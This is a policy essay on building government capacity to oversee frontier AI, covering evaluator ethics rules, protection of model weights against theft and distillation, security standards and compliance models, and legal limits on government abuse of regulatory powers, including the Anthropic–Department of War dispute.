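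The United States already forbids senior bank examiners to work for a bank within a year of supervising it. Congress passed the rule in 2004, after an examiner took a job at Riggs Bank, which he had supervised and which had broken money-laundering laws. Regulators have still been able to recruit examiners since then, though this does not show how much bias the rule prevents. Britain had a weaker system, in which an advisory committee reviewed the jobs that former ministers and senior officials wanted to take but could not enforce its advice. The government abolished the committee in 2025.

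A similar one-year ban for AI evaluators would need an adjustment because there are few frontier developers. An evaluator who had tested models from all five could not work for any of them for a year, which would discourage people from joining the government. The centre could assign each evaluator to only two developers, leaving three possible employers, or it could pay evaluators during the waiting year. If ten people left the 100-person team each year, paying them $190,000 each would cost $1.9 million, less than 5% of the smallest budget in the table.

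## Securing model weights and research secrets

Even a well-staffed testing centre with strict ethics rules can govern only the copies of a model that its developer controls. The European Commission can order a company to recall a model, and American officials may persuade one to delay a release, but neither can recall a stolen copy from a server in another country. Lab security is therefore part of regulatory capacity, even though the companies pay for most of it.

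### What an attacker might take

A leading model's weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief with the weights could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for the $78 million that training cost.

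Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the files are so large. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the developer lets no more than one megabyte a second leave the machines that hold them. Copying the weights out would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

The same connection would carry a 50-kilobyte description of a new training method in a twentieth of a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some methods can be given away without a file, through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting it.

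Some research results are dangerous in themselves. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

Attackers can also use a developer's employees and suppliers to steal weights and secrets. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, and tampering with equipment or software that the developer buys. A developer can reduce these risks by letting few people handle the weights, requiring two people to approve any transfer, and checking what its suppliers can access.

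### Known leaks and thefts

The public record includes leaked weights, stolen research and misuse of a supplier's access:

- **2022 to 2023, Google:** Linwei Ding, a software engineer, stole thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI. His case is described below.
- **Early 2023, OpenAI:** A hacker got into an internal forum and took details of the company's research, as the New York Times reported in July 2024. OpenAI told its staff but not the FBI or the public.
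- **March 2023, Meta:** Someone posted the weights of LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.
- **January 2024, Mistral:** The French company confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked the weights of an older model.
- **April 2026, Anthropic:** Contractors at data-labelling suppliers used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap on the day it learned of it, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

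Ding began his thefts while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 the judge left the trade-secret convictions in place but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).

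On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The United States later imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

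The sentence came four years after the thefts began. Prosecution may deter some employees, but it cannot get the secrets back, and it is little threat to a thief who lives abroad.

In four of the five cases, the culprits already had some legitimate access. That is a good argument for controls on insiders, but it does not show that foreign intelligence services are a small threat. A skilled service tries to leave no trace, so the public record would probably not include its successes.

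### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the security scale that most people in the field now use. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences can probably stop. RAND consulted 32 experts and described 38 ways to attack a developer, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

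The table gives RAND's rough estimate of each attacker's resources and some typical defences. Each level includes the defences of those below it.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | $1,000 and a few days | Strong passwords and prompt software updates |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 and a few weeks | Two-step logins; encrypted weights, kept off laptops |
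| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million and ten people for months | A few central copies, which staff can use but not download |
| **SL4** | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | $10 million and 100 people for a year | Weights that stay encrypted even while the model runs |
| **SL5** | The same services' top-priority operations | $1 billion and 1,000 people for years | Isolated networks, and special hardware that releases answers but never weights |

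RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take years and require help from the national security community. A first draft of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. SL5 is still not ready to adopt, because companies have yet to develop and install much of the hardware it requires.

### Where developers stand in 2026

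Developers do not normally publish their RAND level. On December 4 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Other articles repeated the story, including *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), but the rating comes from two anonymous people. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

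Anthropic's August risk report supports the main point. According to Faisal, the report treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine several unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so the report is good evidence about Anthropic, though weaker evidence about its competitors. The report also fits a rating just below SL3, because SL3 security should stop insiders.

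The exact level therefore remains uncertain, but the evidence is strong that a determined state could steal at least some leading models.

### Distillation is a different problem

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company asks the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones, all without using the original weights. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

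In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models without permission. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object that the companies have broken the American developers' terms of use and hidden behind resellers to collect billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They also think the Chinese government probably knew.

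The claims in an advisory are accusations rather than court findings. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, and that two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several reasons for those developers' progress.

Even perfect protection of weights would not stop distillation, because customers can train their own models on the answers they buy. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost only $100,000. Developers can check who their customers are, look for accounts that act together, hide the model's raw reasoning and warn one another about suspicious buyers. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but a company that sells answers cannot prevent every customer from training on them.

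For a regulator, theft of a model's weights is worse than distillation because the thief immediately gets the exact model, including abilities the developer has not released. A distilled model is an imitation that still takes time and computing power to train.

Rivals also catch up through their own research. According to Ahmed (2026), *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos. That was about five months after UK AISI first tested Mythos Preview. Guarding a model's weights may therefore delay rivals by only months, but software makers can fix many flaws in that time.

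### Voluntary standards

Several leading developers have published promises to strengthen security as their models improve. But *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, found that the companies use different standards and different thresholds for adding protection. These differences make the promises hard for outsiders to compare.

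Developers have a commercial reason to protect their secrets, but it may be too weak because a theft can also harm others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 10% chance each year of losing its weights to a foreign state, and that a theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion. Better defences would halve the chance, at a cost of $1 billion a year. They would reduce the company's expected losses by only $250 million a year, less than they cost, but would reduce everyone else's by $2.5 billion.

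| | Saving from halving the chance of theft | Gain after the $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Company alone** | 5% × $5 billion = $0.25 billion | −$0.75 billion |
| **Company and public** | 5% × $55 billion = $2.75 billion | $1.75 billion |

A company that considers only its own losses would not pay for the defences, even though they would benefit society. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down to improve its security may fall behind one that does not.

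### Conditions on federal contracts

The government can refuse to buy from companies with poor security. The Pentagon already does this through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. The lowest level has 15 basic requirements, which companies check themselves. The middle level has 110 requirements, which an outside assessor will check for most contracts. The highest level adds 24 more, which government assessors check.

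The Pentagon introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) because an earlier system relied on contractors to vouch for their own compliance. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the security controls they had agreed to. The Pentagon announced CMMC that year but began writing it into contracts only in November 2025. Outside assessments are due to become a common contract condition from November 10, 2026. A version for AI labs should require independent checks from the start and build on existing assessors and standards to avoid another six-year wait.

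It would also need a different purpose, because CMMC protects the government's information on a contractor's computers, and model weights belong to the company. The government could instead use its contracts to require any developer that sells it a frontier model to store the model's weights at SL3 now and at SL4 by a fixed date.

This approach works only on companies that want the contracts. If better security costs a developer $500 million and its federal sales bring in $200 million, it may stop selling to the government. Slow certification can also weaken security. Mitch and colleagues describe how delays in FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, led some agencies to use unapproved services.

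### Legal duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and to follow those frameworks. New York's RAISE Act does much the same. Neither law sets a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply even if its framework openly aimed to stop criminals but not foreign states.

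The EU AI Act goes further by requiring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk and the computers that hold them. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must name the attackers they mean to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to SL3. The European AI Office can ask for evidence and the Commission can impose fines, but what counts as "adequate" is very open to dispute.

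All three would be stronger with a minimum level that rises with a model's abilities.

### Direct help from government

The government can help AI companies improve their security without imposing new duties on them. CSET suggests that intelligence agencies share warnings about attackers and teach companies what they have learned from running secure facilities. If the NSA knows that a hostile service has found a flaw in a certain brand of network equipment, it can warn a developer that uses the equipment, and the developer can disconnect it the same day. When the source is too sensitive to reveal, the agency can often advise the company to replace the equipment without explaining why.

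CSET also mentions a dedicated centre where AI companies and security agencies would exchange such warnings. CSET would have military and intelligence research agencies fund work on ways to serve a model to millions of customers without exposing its weights. This is among the hardest problems in reaching SL5, because a model is hard to isolate from the internet when customers need to use it.

Security clearances would let a few staff at each developer receive classified warnings. Mitch and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people in government, AI and cybersecurity, also suggest that government give developers more access to its employee vetting and to its teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses. These test attacks are especially useful because no private tester can fully imitate an intelligence service.

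The government could go further and lend developers secure buildings or help construct them. But companies may fear that accepting this help will eventually give the government control over them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essays Winter and Bullock discuss, has said the government will inevitably take over the most advanced AI work for security reasons. A written agreement that the company keeps ownership and may leave the programme would make cooperation easier.

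### Comparing four compliance models

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes outside AI, covering sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They drew up four models for AI:

1. Congress gives a new institute in the Commerce Department the power to set and enforce security standards.
2. The government approves developers that want to sell to federal agencies.
3. An industry body certifies its members, as payment card companies do for shops that handle card data.
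4. Companies regulate themselves, with help from the government.

The burden and security ratings in the table are RAND's. RAND did not rate speed, so the last column is an estimate based on what each model would need before it could start.

| Model | Enforcement | Burden on companies | Security achieved | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal standards** | Inspections, test attacks, fines and suspension | High | High | Slow: needs a law and new staff |
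| **Approval for federal use** | Loss of approval | Medium | Medium | Moderate: needs new purchasing rules |
| **Industry certification** | Loss of certificate and public exposure | Low | Medium to low | Fast, if competitors agree |
| **Self-regulation with help** | None | Low | Low | Fastest |

Little public data exists on how well companies under the older regimes resisted attacks, so the security ratings are informed judgements. The cases are still useful as warnings. Some American electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary reliability standards, and Congress made such standards enforceable only after the 2003 blackout. Under industry certification, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, and shops with serious weaknesses received certificates.

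Legal powers do not guarantee good enforcement. Between 2010 and 2023, the US office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators while data breaches rose sharply. The government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and in 2023 Congress let the legal authority for the chemical plant programme expire.

A government could combine the four models by offering intelligence and test attacks immediately, then adding contract conditions while Congress writes a law. Only the legal model rates highly against state attackers, so I would eventually use it for the most dangerous AI models. The law should start at SL3, with independent inspection, and require higher levels as an AI model's abilities grow. Requiring SL5 immediately would forbid frontier development, because nobody can meet it yet.

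### Cost, and the advantage to large companies

Stronger security could be very expensive for the companies, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). Researchers would also lose time waiting for approvals and working on isolated computers. If a developer spends $2 billion a year on research and its security rules slow the work by 5%, it loses about $100 million a year, on top of the price of the equipment.

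A company can reduce this loss by protecting the weights more strictly than everything else. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require staff to read the full weights, so staff can work through an interface that prevents copying. Strictly protecting research methods is more disruptive, because researchers need to talk to one another. A sensible law would therefore put its strictest requirements on weights.

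A fixed cost is also a bigger burden for a small developer. Security that costs $50 million a year takes 0.25% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% at one with $500 million. Rules should depend on how dangerous a model is, so that a small company with an ordinary model is exempt. A start-up with a dangerous model should still have to protect it, since thieves would want the model whatever the company's size. The start-up could rent space in a secure data centre, and the government could subsidise the inspection.

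### Open-weight models

A duty to keep weights secret makes no sense for a developer that publishes them. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Supporters of open models may reasonably fear that a security law will become a ban on publication.

RAND leaves published models out of its security levels for this reason. The EU Code also exempts any model less capable than one already available for download. A law can copy these exemptions and leave the decision about publishing to a separate debate. Developers of open models should still protect the weights until release, because an attacker could tamper with a model that millions of people will download.

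### Foreign-born researchers

Many researchers at American AI companies are immigrants, and strict vetting could drive them away. American law generally forbids employers to reject legally authorised workers, such as permanent residents, for not being citizens, unless a federal contract requires citizenship. A badly written security condition in a federal contract could therefore let companies reject these workers, an outcome it should avoid.

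The Justice Department's China Initiative is a warning for efforts to secure AI research. The department started it in 2018 to counter economic espionage and ended it in 2022 after critics said it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin.

Controls on access discriminate less than a citizenship rule and probably work better. A citizenship rule would do nothing about a citizen who accepts a bribe. If nobody acting alone can copy the weights, the company relies less on guessing who is loyal. It can then limit background checks to the few people who administer the protected machines, whatever their nationality. Classified work would still exclude most foreigners, so companies should keep it separate from ordinary research.

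### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Security can become an excuse to keep out evaluators and journalists. It can also make evaluation harder, because testers sometimes need to examine a model's weights or hidden reasoning.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by working inside the secure facility. The public doesn't need the details of a developer's network, but it should know which attackers the defences are meant to stop, who tested them, when, and with what access. The dispute over RAND's assessment of Anthropic shows the need for this disclosure. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by letting a government team test its defences from the inside and publish the resulting security level.

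## Limiting misuse of the new powers

The strongest objection to regulatory capacity is that the government could misuse it. An agency with staff, tests and legal powers will look for reasons to use them, and a government may turn them against its opponents. A government team that tests a company's defences from the inside also learns things it could later use against the company.

Winter and Bullock accept that regulators who are given a hammer may "hallucinate nails", that is, see problems that do not exist. They also say they cannot promise that nobody will abuse new powers. They think the danger of governments entrenching themselves should limit which powers governments get, so they do not recommend expanding emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act.

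### Three dangers

Premature regulation happens when officials act on weak evidence because they can. Political punishment happens when they use a power against a company for what it says or whom it supports. Capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. The table gives a rough judgement of how vulnerable each of the five tools is to each danger.

| Tool | Premature regulation | Political punishment | Capture |
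|---|---|---|---|
| **Information-gathering** | Medium: alarming reports invite hasty rules | High: officials can single out a company or leak its secrets | Medium: companies choose what to emphasise |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Low | Low: officials could use a weak tip as a pretext | Low: employees can bypass managers |
| **Testing** | Medium: one bad score can prompt a ban | Medium: officials can test one company harder | High if access is voluntary |
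| **Hiring** | Low | Medium: a president can replace experts with loyalists | High: most experts come from industry |
| **Lab security** | Medium: standards can grow into licensing | High if contracts depend on it | Medium: large companies may favour costly standards |

Winter and Bullock say their measures are not "weighty substantive authorities that lend themselves to abuse". This claim is least convincing for lab security, because they would make security standards a condition of federal contracts. The government could then claim that a company it dislikes has failed to meet them.

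### Anthropic and the Department of War

The best-known accusation of political punishment in AI began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

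In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep out suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

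Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some of them six months. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He made the designation under two laws, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

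Courts have disagreed over the government's actions against Anthropic. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views and denied it a fair process. The second designation remained in force, and Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

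On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

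### What each side argues

The government says a supplier must not have a veto over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. The government's lawyer told the appeals court in May that Anthropic might invent new "red lines", and that the Pentagon had skipped milder measures because it had to act quickly (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). The majority agreed that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation and cause the operation to fail. It also rejected the retaliation claim.

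Anthropic says that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. It told the appeals court that a department can stop buying a model it distrusts. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that the ruling lets the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

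Everyone accepts that the department may choose its suppliers, but the penalties it added are disputed, and some of the government's conduct is hard to explain. At one meeting Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. On March 4, the day after the formal designation was signed, Michael wrote to the company that "we are very close here". The government also conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models. Its best reply is that trust in a supplier matters in war and that judges are badly placed to assess that trust. Two of the three appeals judges found the designation reasonable, so the law remains unsettled.

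### Which powers the government used

In this dispute, the government relied on procurement law and a presidential order, and it threatened to compel production under an emergency law. It did not use any power to gather information. The dispute supports Winter and Bullock's decision to leave emergency powers out of their plan, though they note that a government might need them in a real emergency.

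Good testing might have protected Anthropic. The department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the department approves it. Michael's memorandum warned that a model could have hidden biases and that its behaviour might drift, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would miss such faults. If officials must explain their own test results, they will find it harder to invent a danger, and the results will also help them prove a real one.

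Compulsory reports could instead have helped an official looking for a pretext. Michael's memorandum, the government's whole written rationale, was four pages long. An official could have added many more pages from the faults the company had been required to report, especially if the company had reported them candidly.

An agency can also punish a company just by demanding information, since answering is expensive. The FTC sent its October demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is some evidence against political targeting. But the president now has much more control over the FTC than he had a year earlier.

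### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to protect some agencies by letting the president remove their leaders only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his priorities. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could.

The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss those who use it on his behalf. It overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. The majority thought presidential control makes abuse easier to punish, because voters know whom to blame. It also argued that agencies independent of the president tend to come under Congress's influence instead.

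An AI regulator with powers like the FTC's would probably have to answer to the president. The Court called three of those powers executive: making binding rules, enforcing them through the agency's own hearings, and suing companies. It contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", described in an earlier case as helping Congress to legislate. A body that only tested models and reported to Congress might therefore keep some independence. Its case for independence would be weaker if it could also force companies to hand over models.

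The decision casts doubt on other protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court did not settle whether the president can directly remove officials appointed by the head of a department, and that the ruling may affect civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion was "extraordinarily broad" and made no exception for civil service protections. A fixed term for the director of the Commerce Department's testing centre, or a contract that protects its evaluators from arbitrary dismissal, might not stop a president determined to remove them.

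Congress can still control how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes, so that the president's party needs support from the other party. But the president could fire the members who object. If the thresholds depend only on the number of remaining members, those members can then do as the president wishes. If the thresholds also include empty seats, the agency may be unable to act until the Senate confirms replacements.

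### When the White House is the feared abuser

Winter and Bullock's main answer to overzealous regulators is oversight by elected politicians, meaning the White House and Congress in the United States and the European Parliament in the EU. Such oversight works against an agency that exceeds its instructions, but not when the instructions themselves are abusive. In the Anthropic case, the president announced the ban himself. The White House's control over the Commerce Department's testing centre is another reason not to count on the president's staff to supervise neutrally.

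Congress is a better check in principle. One of the laws that Hegseth used requires the secretary to notify congressional committees and explain the basis for a designation. He sent the committees letters when he made the designation, and the letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered. Committees can hold hearings or withhold money, but a committee led by the president's party may not want to. Judge Lin overturned one designation, but only after six months, and Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

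A better defence of their plan is that some tools protect the public without giving the government much more power to threaten it. The government could already refuse contracts, block exports and invoke emergency laws, and a team of evaluators adds little to those powers. In the earlier worked example, *q* measured only the misuse that new capacity adds, so it would be low for evaluators. A compulsory reporting rule adds more, so it needs tighter limits.

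Winter and Bullock also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that tests have shown to refuse illegal orders. This could restrain an official who orders a crime. It would not have settled the Anthropic dispute, because the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses and Anthropic was worried about surveillance that the law does not yet forbid.

### Capture by the industry

Relying on developers for voluntary access can influence American and British testers even if none of them is corrupt. They might soften a sentence or delay a report to keep a developer from withdrawing access, since losing even one developer would leave a large gap in their work.

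Agencies also depend on the industry for expertise, and rules on shareholdings and future jobs do not change how people hired from the industry think. An evaluator who learned her methods at a company may consider them adequate because she has never used any others. Britain's hiring from frontier labs helped its testing but increased this risk.

Officials can depend on an AI company and still threaten it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he threatened Anthropic, and in April White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos.

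Measures that guard against regulatory capture can make it easier for officials to punish companies for political reasons. Compulsory access to models stops a company from withdrawing, but it also gives officials another way to harass the company. The law could reduce both dangers by requiring the same access from every developer above a threshold, so that officials cannot choose their targets. Where access stays voluntary, the agency should publish a list of its agreements with developers and announce when one ends. It could also pay university researchers with no industry funding to check some of its conclusions.

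### A checklist of limits

After *Slaughter*, limits on what an agency may do are legally safer than limits on whom the president may fire. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

| Limit | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose limits on information** | Officials cannot use safety reports in unrelated disputes | One agency may be unable to act on what another knows |
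| **Expiry date** | Congress must decide whether the power is still useful | The power may lapse through neglect, and recruits may doubt the job will last |
| **Separating testers from enforcers** | Companies can be more candid, and testers have no penalties to justify | Warnings take longer to reach someone who can act |
| **Reports to the legislature** | Politicians outside the executive learn how officials use the power | Staff time, and a risk of leaks |
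| **Inspector general** | An investigator inside the government can read secret files | The president may dismiss the inspector |
| **Court review** | A company can challenge an abusive demand before a judge | Companies can use lawsuits to delay |
| **Published statistics** | Outsiders can spot unusual or unequal use | With few companies, numbers may reveal a confidential inquiry |

Separating the body that collects reports from the regulator has a good record in aviation. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports with the aviation regulator.

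Other limits have failed under pressure. In 1942 Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living in Washington. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but reinstated no one. An expiry date can also remove a useful power by accident, as happened when the chemical plant security programme lapsed.

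### The checklist applied to a reporting rule

The clauses below show how these limits might look in a law that revived the abandoned BIS rule. Congress would have to pass a new statute, which would avoid the old argument over the Defense Production Act.

1. **Duty.** Each quarter, every developer of a model above the threshold shall send the Reporting Office its safety test results and a description of how it protects the model's weights. The Office shall ask all developers the same standard questions.
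2. **Further questions.** The Office may ask one developer more questions if it first records the specific risk that prompted them.
3. **Purpose.** The government may use a report only to assess or reduce a risk of serious harm from AI. No agency may rely on a report to exclude a developer from contracts unless the agency's own tests confirm the danger.
4. **Separation.** The Office may not impose penalties. It may refer a danger or violation to an enforcement agency in a signed statement that sets out the evidence.
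5. **Court review.** A developer may ask a federal court within 14 days to cancel or narrow a question under clause 2. The court shall rule within 30 days. The developer must answer in the meantime only if the Office certifies an imminent risk to life.
6. **Congress.** Every six months the Office shall send the senior member of each party on the responsible committees a list of its referrals, with the evidence and the milder measures it considered.
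7. **Inspector general.** The department's inspector general shall check each year who has read the reports and why, and shall send the findings to Congress and the Office at the same time.
8. **Statistics.** Each year the Office shall publish the number of further questions, referrals and court challenges for each developer. It may delay a figure by up to a year to protect an open inquiry.
9. **Expiry.** The duty to report ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The limits on using and disclosing past reports do not expire.

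Clause 3 would have stopped the Pentagon from building its case against Anthropic on compulsory reports alone. The drawback is that the Pentagon might keep using a faulty model for some weeks while it repeated a test. Clause 6 names both parties because a committee chair from the president's party might ignore a worrying list.

The statistics would make uneven questioning easy to spot. If the Office sent five developers 40 further questions in a year, an even split would be eight each. If one developer received 25, journalists would know to ask whether it had had more accidents than its rivals or had angered the president. The law's seven-year term is a compromise. If the Office needs three years to become competent, a five-year law would give Congress only two years of useful experience to judge it by.

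Court review is the most important of these limits, because a company can seek it without help from anyone in the government. A president can fire the head of the Office and the inspector general, and his party in Congress can ignore the reports, but neither can stop a developer from going to court. The deadline in clause 5 matters because a company that has to wait six months for a ruling may give in first.
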